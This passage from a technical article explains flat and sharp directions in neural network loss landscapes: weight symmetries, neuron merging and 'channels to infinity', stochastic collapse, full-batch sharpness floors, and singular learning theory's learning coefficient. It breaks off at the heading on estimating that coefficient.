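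**Softmax shifts.** A classifier usually turns its output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same vector to the last layer's weights for every class changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. With h neurons feeding the last layer, this gives h flat directions, plus one for the biases. Because the symmetry is a shift, its generator is constant, so J is zero and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each of these directions at every point in parameter space. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani's 2026 paper, proves this for any network that has a fully connected final layer and is trained with cross-entropy.

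Normalisation layers add their own scaling symmetry. Other architectures have fewer continuous symmetries. In a tanh network, for example, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged, but rescaling them does not. The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites proofs that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks with the same function can differ only by such sign flips and the order of their neurons. These changes are discrete, so a flat direction between the hidden layers of such a network needs another explanation.

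### Why permutation gives none

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! possible orders, so each minimum usually has an enormous number of equivalent copies. But a swap has no strength s that can be taken toward zero, so there is no generator to differentiate along and the derivation above doesn't apply. The symmetry guarantees that a second minimum exists elsewhere, but it doesn't determine the loss at the points in between, which may be higher.

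Permutations don't change curvature either. They only relabel the coordinates, so all the copies have the same Hessian eigenvalues.

### Counting them in a small network

Take a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and ten output classes. With biases it has 79,510 parameters.

| Symmetry | Flat directions in general | In this network | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU rescaling | One per hidden neuron | 100 | 0.13% |
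| Softmax shift | h, plus 1 for the biases | 101 | 0.13% |
| Permutation | None | 0 | 0% |
| Invertible matrix, if the hidden neurons were linear instead of ReLU | h², for moderate h | 10,000 | 12.6% |

The ReLU version has 201 exact flat directions, about one for every 400 parameters. Widening the hidden layer hardly changes the share due to rescaling, because each new neuron adds one rescaling direction along with 784 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights.

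In very small networks, exact symmetries can make a large share of the directions in parameter space flat. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* works through a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases. At the minima it studies, rescaling gives four independent flat directions and softmax shifts give two more, for a total of six in a 12-dimensional parameter space. Arjevani finds that in general such directions account for a vanishing fraction of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues. Exact symmetries therefore do not explain most of the bulk in ordinary ReLU networks.

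### A model with two weights

The loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

is the earlier example of a network with one weight in each of two layers, with the weights now called a and b. Its Hessian is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 2ab − 1 |
| **b** | 2ab − 1 | a² |

The minima, where ab = 1, form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Rescaling moves the parameters along each curve. At a minimum, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian equal 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 along the generator (a, −b) and a² + b² along (b, a).

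The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16.06 at (4, ¼). Both settings multiply every input by 1, so they perform identically on any test data. But gradient descent with a learning rate η of 0.2 is stable near the first and unstable near the second, because stability requires a sharpness below 2/η, which is 10.

This goes further than the earlier valley example, ½(1 + z²)x², whose changing curvature was put in by hand. The curvature here changes because two layers are multiplied together, which happens in every deep network.

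### Orbits contain arbitrarily sharp points

Moving further along the curve, to (100, 0.01) and beyond, makes the sharpness as large as we like. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved the same for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, at any minimum where the Hessian is not entirely zero.

Suppose the two layers have weights θ₁ and θ₂, and rescaling takes them to αθ₁ and θ₂/α. Differentiating the invariance twice shows that rescaling divides the Hessian entries for two first-layer weights by α², multiplies those for two second-layer weights by α², and leaves mixed entries unchanged. A nonzero Hessian at a minimum must have a positive diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to the first layer, the sharpness after rescaling is at least γ/α², which grows without limit as α approaches zero. If γ belongs to the second layer, the sharpness is at least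 α²γ, which grows without limit as α increases.

In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n parameters, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen bound. They shrink the weights in all layers except the smallest, and enlarge the smallest layer's weights to compensate.

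They made this argument against the claim that flat minima generalise better, since rescaling changes the sharpness of a minimum but not the network's predictions on new data. It matters just as much for measurements over time, because a fall in sharpness may only reflect a change in the relative scale of the layers' weights, with the network's function unchanged.

Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the two-weight model, the sharpness a² + b² is never below 2 when ab = 1. For K weights x₁, …, x_K whose product must be 1, the sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the 1/xᵢ². This sum is at least K, and it equals K when every weight is 1 or −1. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) uses this product of single weights to explain why its lower bound on sharpness grows linearly with depth. It also proves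 that a deep linear network's minima can be arbitrarily sharp if one of the weight matrices is small enough, just as a small xᵢ makes 1/xᵢ² large.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, extend the result beyond ReLU rescaling. Their sharpness lemma concerns symmetries that take θ to e^(sA)θ, where A is a symmetric matrix. At such a point, the Hessian trace is

Σ e^(−2sαᵢ) hᵢ,

where the αᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and hᵢ is the original curvature along the i-th eigenvector of A. If some hᵢ is positive while its αᵢ is not zero, the trace at a minimum diverges as s goes to plus or minus infinity. The largest eigenvalue then has to diverge as well, since the trace can't exceed it by more than a factor of the number of parameters. In the two-weight model, A has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, and the trace along the orbit is e^(−2s)b² + e^(2s)a².

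*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* gives the corresponding formula for a two-layer linear network with the squared loss. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and the network has m outputs, the Hessian trace is

‖W₂‖² Tr Σ + m Tr(W₁ΣW₁ᵀ).

Multiplying one matrix by a large number and dividing the other by it preserves the function but drives the trace to infinity.

Some symmetry orbits have the same curvature throughout. A softmax shift adds a constant to the parameters, so the Hessian is identical along its orbit. Rotating the hidden neurons in a linear network also rotates the Hessian's eigenvectors but doesn't change its eigenvalues. Moving along these flat directions therefore can't flatten the landscape.

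### Why gradient flow does not find the flat end

Since gradient flow always moves perpendicular to the orbits, it never slides along one. In the two-weight model, write e = ab − 1 for the error. Gradient flow then obeys da/dt = −eb and db/dt = −ea, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2eab + 2eab = 0.

The difference a² − b² keeps its initial value, c, for the whole run. When training reaches ab = 1, this difference also determines the sharpness:

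a² + b² = √(c² + 4).

A run that starts at (2, 0) has c = 4 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49), with a sharpness of 4.47. It does not approach the minimum with sharpness 2 on the same curve. Sharpness can rise or fall on the way to the valley. It rises from 4.24 to 4.47 in the run from (2, 0) and falls from 11.40 to 8.25 in the run from (3, 1). In both runs, sharpness changes because the error is shrinking, and it stops changing once the loss reaches zero.

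The same argument applies to each neuron in a ReLU network. Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming weights (including the bias) and its outgoing weights stays constant. For two linear layers, the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant. Zhao and colleagues use such conserved quantities as coordinates along the valley of minima, and find that gradient flow from common initialisations reaches only a small part of it.

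According to Yang and Ziyin, for a symmetry to have a conserved quantity under gradient flow, its generator has to be the gradient of some function C, which is then the conserved quantity. A symmetry that takes θ to e^(sA)θ has generator Aθ, which is the gradient of ½θᵀAθ if A is symmetric, the same condition as in the sharpness lemma. So the symmetries the lemma covers, whose orbits can contain arbitrarily sharp points, also have a conserved quantity that keeps gradient flow from drifting toward flatter points.

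Gradient flow obeys these conservation laws, so the late drop in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues saw under gradient flow can't have come from movement along a symmetry orbit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the rescaling created a large imbalance between the layers, which gradient flow would have preserved. If the layers did return to their earlier balance, finite steps or batch noise must have broken the conservation law.

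Any process that reduces the imbalance enough would lead to a flat minimum. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, where the loss is ‖XY − M‖² and the conserved quantity is XᵀX − YYᵀ. Starting at any global minimum and moving downhill on the squared size of this quantity, instead of on the loss, leads to a flat global minimum. A minimum is flat exactly when the largest singular values of X and Y both equal the square root of the largest singular value of M. This condition doesn't require perfect balance, though in the two-weight model only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) satisfy it.

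## Neurons that merge, switch off or diverge during training

A network's exact symmetries are the same at every step of training, so the number of flat directions they guarantee can't grow. Other flat directions depend on the current weights. For example, if two neurons become copies of each other, or a neuron stops responding to the training data, many weights no longer have a separate effect on the output. Training that moves toward such configurations can add zero or near-zero eigenvalues late in a run. Whether sharpness also falls depends on how the degeneracy arises, and in one case sharpness grows without limit.

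### Splitting a neuron in two

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output,

f(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j (including its bias), aⱼ is its output weight and σ is a smooth activation function. Suppose this network is at a critical point. Now replace one neuron, with weights w and a, by two neurons that both have input weights w and have output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. Together they contribute exactly what the original neuron did, whatever the value of γ, so the larger network has a whole line of parameter settings with equal loss.

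Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that every point on this line is a critical point. The gradient for each copy's output weight equals the original neuron's, and the gradient for its input weights is the original's multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. The original gradients are zero, so the new ones are too.

The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the line. To find out whether the line consists of minima or saddle points, move the copies apart by giving them the input weights w + (1 − γ)δ and w − γδ. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by about

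½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ,

where B is the average of ℓ′(f) a σ″(w·x) xxᵀ over the examples. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, some choice of δ lowers the loss and the line has no stretch of minima. If the original network was at a minimum and B has only positive eigenvalues, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are minima. If B has only negative eigenvalues, the minima lie outside that range. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, call such a stretch of minima a plateau saddle, because saddle points border it.

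B contains the error ℓ′, so this curvature belongs to the residual term and disappears when the network fits every example. The Gauss–Newton matrix has no curvature in these directions at any stage, so a duplicate neuron adds as many zero eigenvalues to that matrix as it adds parameters. In the earlier network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten classes, one duplicate adds 795 zero eigenvalues, compared with 201 from all the exact symmetries together. When two existing neurons merge, the increase may be smaller than 795, because in a network with more parameters than data many of those directions were already flat.

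Duplication alone doesn't reduce sharpness, because the same line contains both flatter and sharper points. The Gauss–Newton curvature for moving the pair's input weights is γ² + (1 − γ)² times the original neuron's, a factor of ½ for an even split and 181 at γ = 10.

Martinelli and colleagues tested how often training ends with exactly duplicated neurons. They trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a two-dimensional regression task, using gradient flow until convergence. Between 10% and 30% of runs ended on a plateau saddle when the networks had no biases, but almost none did when biases were included. They also cite theoretical arguments that plateau saddles are very unlikely in networks with several layers or several outputs. Exact duplication is therefore probably not a common source of flat directions in realistic networks trained with gradient flow.

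### Channels to infinity

Gradient flow that starts near one of these lines often ends up in another region that looks flat. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along such a channel, the input weights of two neurons converge while their output weights diverge, one toward plus infinity and the other toward minus infinity.

The large contributions nearly cancel, and what remains is a derivative. Write the two input vectors as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1 and ε is half the distance between them. Let c = a₁ + a₂ and m = ε(a₁ − a₂). The pair's contribution to the output is then

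(c/2) [σ(w·x + εΔ·x) + σ(w·x − εΔ·x)] + m · [σ(w·x + εΔ·x) − σ(w·x − εΔ·x)] / 2ε.

The last fraction is a central finite difference, the standard numerical estimate of a derivative. As ε shrinks with c and m fixed, the whole expression approaches

c σ(w·x) + m (Δ·x) σ′(w·x).

The first term is an ordinary neuron. The second is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input scaled by a gate, here σ′(w·x). With c = 0, m = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, the output weights are 50 and −50. Halving ε changes them to 100 and −100 but barely changes the function, because the finite difference's error, which is proportional to ε², was already small.

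The same algebra explains why the channel is flat. Near its end, the loss is about L₀ + hε², where L₀ is the limiting loss and h is a positive constant if the channel is attractive. In terms of the difference between the output weights, D = a₁ − a₂ = m/ε, the loss is

L₀ + hm²/D².

The slope of the loss along the channel shrinks like 1/D³ and its curvature like 1/D⁴. But a small change in either neuron's input weights has an effect proportional to that neuron's output weight, so the Gauss–Newton curvature in those directions grows like D². Doubling D therefore cuts the curvature along the channel to a sixteenth and quadruples the sharpness.

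Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from ordinary random starting weights to see how often training enters such channels. The tasks were the same kind of regression problem, in up to 16 dimensions, and four families of random functions of varying roughness. They counted a run as reaching a channel if the parameters had become very large, two input vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and over 90% of each update lay within the weights forming the channel. They report that the probability of reaching a channel was substantial on every dataset and higher for rougher target functions. Channels also appeared in every layer of networks with three hidden layers.

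They then tracked the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues during training on one of these datasets. In the channel runs, the largest eigenvalue kept growing and ended higher than at ordinary minima, while the smallest ended closer to zero. In a separate test on an 81-parameter network, sharpness grew in proportion to 1/ε², as the theory predicts.

A channel therefore adds a near-zero eigenvalue while raising both the sharpness and the trace. Someone who looked only at the smallest eigenvalues would conclude that the landscape was flattening.

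With a finite learning rate η, the rising sharpness also stops training from going far along a channel. In an example with two neurons, SGD and Adam entered the channel easily but got stuck once the sharpness reached about 2/η. Since sharpness grows like 1/ε², the smallest ε they reach is proportional to √η, so a learning rate 100 times smaller gets training only ten times closer to the end of the channel. The stopping point looks like an ordinary flat minimum with finite weights, although its sharpness is at the stability limit. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also stops training partway along the channel.

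### Symmetric configurations trap training

The symmetry between two neurons in the same layer is discrete, so it creates no flat direction of its own, but it can still restrict training. If two neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them the same gradient, and they stay identical. Similarly, a neuron whose weights and bias are all zero stays at zero, provided σ(0) = 0. The gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and the gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so both gradients are zero.

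In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call these configurations invariant sets because SGD can't leave them at any learning rate or batch size. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 such sets for vanished neurons, one per neuron, and 4,950 for identical neurons, one per pair.

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) traces both cases to mirror symmetry. Suppose a reflection R of the parameters leaves the loss unchanged for every example. The mirror is the set of points where Rθ = θ. Differentiating ℓ(Rθ) = ℓ(θ) at such a point gives R∇ℓ = ∇ℓ, so the gradient has no component that could move the parameters off the mirror. Swapping two neurons is a reflection whose mirror contains every setting in which they are identical. Flipping the signs of all of a tanh neuron's weights is another reflection, and its mirror contains every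 setting in which those weights are zero.

These results explain why training can't leave a symmetric configuration, but not why it would approach one. Near the mirror, the loss depends on the distance s from it as

L(s) ≈ L(0) + ½ξs²,

with no linear term, because s and −s give the same loss. If the curvature ξ is negative, plain gradient flow moves away. Weight decay and gradient noise can each reverse that.

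Weight decay adds ½κ‖θ‖² to the loss, which adds κ to the curvature in every direction. Once κ exceeds −ξ, the mirror attracts nearby weights. In the two-weight model ½(ab − 1)², the curvature at the origin is −1 along a = b, so training collapses to (0, 0) when κ is above 1. The original loss is less sharp at the origin than at the minimum (1, 1), with sharpness 1 compared with 2, but its value at the origin is ½ instead of zero. The minimum also has a flat direction, which the origin lacks.

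That happens because the error is still large. When a neuron vanishes, all the Gauss–Newton curvature for its weights disappears, leaving only the residual term, which links its incoming and outgoing weights. This term produces pairs of eigenvalues with opposite signs, whose size depends on the errors of the rest of the network. These eigenvalues all approach zero only if the remaining neurons fit the data well.

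**Noise.** Different batches give different curvatures near the mirror. With batch curvature ξₜ at step t, SGD updates the distance by

s(t+1) = (1 − ηξₜ) s(t).

Suppose ηξₜ is −0.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is −0.05, so full-batch gradient descent multiplies s by 1.05 at every step and moves away from the mirror. SGD multiplies s by 1.6 on about half the steps and by 0.5 on the rest. Two steps, one of each kind, multiply s by 0.8, so the distance typically shrinks. After 100 steps, full-batch descent has increased s about 130-fold, while a typical SGD run has reduced it to about 0.000014 of its starting value.

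In general, collapse requires the average of log|1 − ηξ| to be negative. For moderate learning rates, Ziyin approximates this condition as

η > −2 E[ξ] / E[ξ²],

where E denotes the average over batches. Noisier batches raise E[ξ²] and so lower the learning rate at which collapse begins. Chen and colleagues derive a corresponding condition from a continuous approximation to SGD. They stress that the noise can draw training to a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss. This makes collapse different from noise-driven drift along a valley of minima, where the loss stays at its minimum.

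### Neurons that merge in larger networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, to avoid ReLU's extra rescaling symmetry. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10%. After long training, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons.

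Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the layer width doubled from 256 to 512, which suggests that collapse had removed surplus capacity. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects than the theory suggests.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.1, and training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. They kept training at that rate for different lengths of time before cutting it to 0.01. The longer they waited, the fewer independent neurons remained just before the cut, and the higher the test accuracy was after it. So a network can keep becoming more redundant while its loss curve looks flat.

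This is good evidence that degeneracy can grow late in training, but not yet that curvature falls, because the researchers counted neurons and did not measure Hessian eigenvalues. The loss had also plateaued at a value that depended on the noise, well before the network reached its lowest attainable loss.

Collapse caused by noise can also reverse. Chen and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network fails to learn a pattern of strength S in the data while S < ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ measures the gradient noise. Cutting the learning rate lowers this threshold, and the network starts to learn the patterns that are now above it. Patterns whose weights had come closest to zero take the longest to escape it.

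Weight decay has a similar effect in practice. When Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, neurons in the last hidden layer formed blocks with highly correlated activity, which were rare without weight decay. In a separate matrix factorisation experiment, strong gradient noise produced solutions of lower rank. This effect vanished when Ziyin added connections that removed the rotation symmetry, which supports the claim that the symmetry causes the collapse.

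Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, combine these results into the hypothesis that a network first breaks symmetries as it learns and may restore some later, when regularisation dominates. In one experiment, they started a network with tiny, nearly identical weights, and its loss fell fastest when neurons became distinct from one another. If restoration follows, the number of flat directions should fall early in training and rise late. Chen and colleagues' neuron counts are consistent with the late rise, although their networks were trained under strong noise.

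Merging need not reduce either sharpness or the trace. Take two linear neurons with one input and the loss

½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)².

At any minimum, the sharpness and the trace both equal a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂². This sum is 2 if one neuron has vanished and the other has a₁ = b₁ = 1, or if the neurons are identical and all four weights are about 0.71. It is also 2 if one neuron supplies 80% of the output and the other 20%, as long as each has equal incoming and outgoing weights. Balancing the weights within each neuron can lower the curvature here, but making the neurons identical or removing one has no further effect. In larger networks, collapse may also change the outliers, but the symmetry argument guarantees only that the Gauss–Newton matrix has more zero eigenvalues.

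### Inactive neurons and redundant activations

Neurons don't have to be identical to be redundant. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the flat directions that arise when a layer's activations are linearly dependent on the training data. Suppose the activations f₁, f₂, … of a layer satisfy

Σ cⱼ fⱼ(x) = 0

for every training example. Adding a multiple of the vector c to the weights leading into any neuron of the next layer then changes nothing. One such relation gives one flat direction for each neuron in the next layer, so a layer that feeds 100 neurons gains 100. Because the loss doesn't change at all, these are true degrees of freedom and not just directions with zero second derivative.

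Similarly, if some combination of a layer's inputs has no first-order effect on the network's output for any training example, the weights feeding that combination have zero Gauss–Newton curvature. This gives one zero eigenvalue for each neuron in the previous layer. Changing these weights may still change the loss through terms beyond second order.

An inactive ReLU neuron combines both effects. If its input is negative for every training example, small changes to its incoming weights leave it off, and its outgoing weights multiply zero. In the example network with 784 inputs, small changes to any of the neuron's 795 parameters therefore leave the training loss exactly the same. If a neuron is active on only some examples, its weights still affect the loss on those examples.

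Bushnaq and colleagues also identify a form of redundancy specific to ReLU and similar functions. Two neurons are synchronised if they switch on for exactly the same training examples. Their weights can then be mixed as if the neurons were linear. A block of n synchronised neurons has up to n² flat directions, compared with n from ordinary rescaling. If all 100 neurons in a hidden layer were synchronised, the layer would have 10,000 flat directions, as a linear layer does.

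Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that exact dependence and exact synchronisation are unlikely in real networks, but approximate versions give near-zero eigenvalues. If the activations vary along some direction with a root-mean-square size of τ, the Gauss–Newton curvature for the weights that act on that direction is proportional to τ². Reducing τ from 1 to 0.01 therefore lowers the curvature by a factor of 10,000.

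The effect on the spectrum depends on which activations shrink. If the small ones disappear while the large ones stay the same, the bulk contracts and the trace falls slightly, but the sharpness hardly changes. If activations shrink across a whole layer, the curvature for its outgoing weights falls in every direction, and the largest eigenvalue can fall too unless it comes from another layer. A recent set of experiments found an extreme case of this layer-wide shrinkage.

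### The Flatland experiments

Galli, Fox and colleagues (*Flatland*, 2026) trained image classifiers by full-batch gradient descent with the largest learning rates that still converged. At each step, their method doubled or halved the learning rate to find nearly the largest value that kept the loss below a weighted average of its earlier values. The loss could therefore rise for a while, as it does at the edge of stability. Most experiments used about 5,000 images and the squared loss, averaged over the classes.

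In many of these runs, sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and stayed there. This is the lowest value possible for a network whose last layer has biases, because the second derivative of the squared loss with respect to each of those biases is 2/K, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can't be lower than any entry on its diagonal. The minimum is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for 100.

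For the last layer's weights, the corresponding block is 2/K times the average of zzᵀ, repeated once per class, where z is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. The trace for the weights and biases together is therefore

2(1 + average ‖z‖²).

If the activations are almost zero, only the bias contribution remains. There are then K eigenvalues of 2/K, which add up to a trace of 2. In Galli and colleagues' measurements, the K largest eigenvalues were equal and the trace of the whole Hessian was about 2.

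They also counted activations below 10⁻⁶ in each layer. In at least one layer, these made up over 95% of the total, and sometimes nearly 99%. The count covers every combination of neuron and training image, so a figure of 95% could mean that 95% of the neurons were inactive on all images, or that each neuron responded to a different 5% of the images.

In the runs that stayed at exactly 2/K, training accuracy never rose above the level of random guessing. These runs reached the floor early, often within 100 iterations. With ten classes, their loss was stuck near 0.09, the value for a network that gives every class an output of 1/10. The gradients in the hidden layers dropped to around 10⁻⁴, so mainly the biases of the last layer could still change. The Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues, so the networks were at saddle points. Below the top K, the eigenvalues came in pairs that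 summed to zero. Vanished neurons produce the same pattern when errors remain, but Galli and colleagues leave its origin for future work.

In successful runs, sharpness stayed slightly above 2/K. These runs reached low sharpness later than failed runs, after roughly 800 to 3,200 iterations in the examples examined closely, and often achieved very low training loss and high test accuracy. Their hidden layers kept larger gradients. But they also had a very high share of near-zero activations, so that share alone can't distinguish a network that has learned from one that has stopped learning. With this method and the squared loss, every ResNet-34 run failed and every VGG-11 run succeeded.

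The distinction also holds for cross-entropy, but the floor is different. For the biases of the last layer, the Hessian block is

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the full Hessian averages this block over the examples. A network that gives every class the same probability has a largest eigenvalue of 1/K in this block, even if all its hidden activations are zero. A network that is certain of the correct class has none. Galli and colleagues found runs in which sharpness fell far below 1/K, to about 10⁻⁴ in one case, and in those runs the training loss was also very small. The fall in such runs fits the loss of cross-entropy curvature as predictions become confident, with no need for inactive neurons.

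Near-zero activations can therefore lower both the largest eigenvalue and the trace, unlike a few merged neurons. But in the failed runs this effect appears at the start of training, so they aren't examples of late flattening. The successful runs are closer to late flattening, although the experiments don't isolate how much of their low sharpness comes from inactive units.

Large learning rates contributed to both outcomes. Galli and colleagues raised the learning rate of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 to 125, above the number of classes K, and the network reached the floor within 50 iterations even without their search method. When they stopped the increase at 90, the network avoided the floor and learned better. Keeping the rate below K in the other experiments also turned failed runs into successful ones. When the learning rate η equals K, the stability limit 2/η equals the floor of 2/K. Any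 higher rate would need a sharpness below the floor, which the network can't reach.

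## Singular learning theory and degeneracy that the Hessian misses

A zero Hessian eigenvalue means only that the loss has no quadratic term along some direction. At w = 0, the second derivative of w² is 2, and that of w⁴ is 0. The second derivative is also 0 for a parameter that never affects the loss, so counting zero eigenvalues does not distinguish this case from w⁴, which is minimized only at w = 0.

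These cases differ in the volume of parameters with a loss below a small tolerance ε. For w², this volume is the width of an interval, 2ε^(1/2), and for w⁴ it is 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. If ε then shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times narrower. For the ignored parameter, the interval doesn't shrink.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions, turns this exponent into a general measure. Near a minimum w*, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves for small ε like

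V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a lower value means a more degenerate minimum. The whole number m is the multiplicity. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples, including the first three below.

| Loss near the minimum | Zero Hessian eigenvalues | λ | m |
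|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 0 of 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ ignored | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 of 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a single direction, each quadratic direction adds ½ to λ, each quartic direction adds ¼, and each direction the loss does not depend on adds nothing. The second and third losses have the same λ, although only the second has an exactly flat direction.

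In the last example, two flat lines cross. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero on both axes, and at the origin the whole Hessian is zero. Up to a constant, this is the loss for a linear neuron with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ when the rest of the network already fits the data. λ is ½ at the origin, as it is elsewhere on the axes, so the crossing raises the multiplicity but doesn't change λ. The higher multiplicity increases the volume of low loss. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below 0.0001 over an area of about 0.22, compared with 0.04 for w₁² alone.

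The learning coefficient λ does not measure curvature. The losses 100w² and 0.01w² both have λ = ½. In the two-weight model ½(ab − 1)², λ is ½ at every minimum, while the sharpness ranges from 2 to infinity. Training could therefore reach much flatter minima without changing λ, and λ could fall while sharpness rises.

### Why a Bayesian posterior favours degenerate solutions

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution φ(w) over the parameters and reweights it by how well each setting explains n training examples. The result is the posterior distribution. If ℓₙ is the average negative log-likelihood of the examples, a region W receives a share of the posterior proportional to e^(−Fₙ(W)), where

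Fₙ(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−nℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

is the region's free energy. Watanabe's formula approximates it for large n, when w* is the best setting in the region:

Fₙ(W) ≈ nℓₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The remaining error stays bounded as n grows. If two solutions have the same loss but coefficients of 10 and 11, then, up to a constant factor, the first has about n times the posterior probability of the second, or 10,000 times for 10,000 examples.

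Loss matters more as the data grow, because its term is proportional to n. Suppose solution A has λ = 5 and solution B has λ = 10, but B's loss is lower by 0.01. Ignoring the constants, A has the larger share of the posterior up to about 4,200 examples, and B does beyond that. Transitions typically go in this direction, toward lower loss and less degeneracy. A late fall in λ would instead mean more degeneracy, though it would also lower the free energy if the loss stayed the same.

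### Why stochastic gradient descent needs its own argument

The n in the formula counts training examples, not training steps. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the dataset stays fixed during a run, so the theory can rank solutions but can't determine when SGD moves between them. The posterior also weights regions by volume regardless of how hard they are to reach, while SGD follows one path from one starting point.

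SGD with a constant learning rate approximates Bayesian sampling under restrictive assumptions. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker model its late behaviour as diffusion through a porous medium. They derive that its local steady state, if one exists, resembles a tempered posterior corrected for how accessible each region is. This correction could matter a great deal because batch noise can disappear along the directions that make a region degenerate.

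In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) tested this on landscapes with one or two parameters. The models were y = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial, and the targets were pure noise, so the expected loss was Q(w)², up to constants.

The first landscape, (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, has a quadratic minimum with λ = ½ and a quartic one with λ = ¼. With a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 20 and w₀ = 1.8, nearly all of the 10,000 runs ended in the quartic basin within 500 steps, in line with the Bayesian preference. But degeneracy may not have caused the escape. For the loss that Corlouer defines, the sharpness at the quadratic minimum is 16w₀⁴, or about 168, close to the stability limit of 200. The runs may have escaped by overshooting the minimum, which would explain why the escape rate depended strongly on sharpness and the learning rate, and much less on batch size.

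The loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ has two degenerate minima, at w₀ and −w₀. The posterior concentrates on w₀, where λ is 1/6. But in Corlouer's experiments, SGD runs that started near −w₀ stayed there until the runs ended, with or without momentum.

The two-dimensional landscapes have no barrier to cross. In (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², every point on the line w₁ = 0 is a minimum, with λ = ½ away from the origin and ⅓ at the origin. Away from the origin, the loss across the line is quadratic, with curvature proportional to w₂⁴. The full gradient is zero on the line, but gradients from individual batches still push the parameters off it, to where the loss decreases toward the origin. The SGD runs zigzagged along the valley toward the origin, and so toward both lower curvature and lower λ, but slowed so much that they had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

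The result changes if w₁² becomes w₁⁴. The loss across the line is then quartic and every batch gradient is zero on the line, so the runs stopped when they reached it. Their distance from the origin stayed constant, while the posterior gradually concentrated on the origin. Corlouer treats the origin as the more degenerate point, but λ is ¼ both there and on the rest of the line, and only the multiplicity differs. The posterior therefore favors the origin only weakly, by a factor that grows like log n instead of a power of n. The one-dimensional runs that stayed at the quartic minimum are better evidence that SGD and the posterior can favor different values of λ.

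Corlouer explains the results by showing that, in these models, the covariance of the batch noise is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point. SGD therefore has no noise along a flat direction and can move along it only with the help of a curved one. The derivation assumes that the model is linear in its input, which neural networks generally are not.

### Estimating the coefficient

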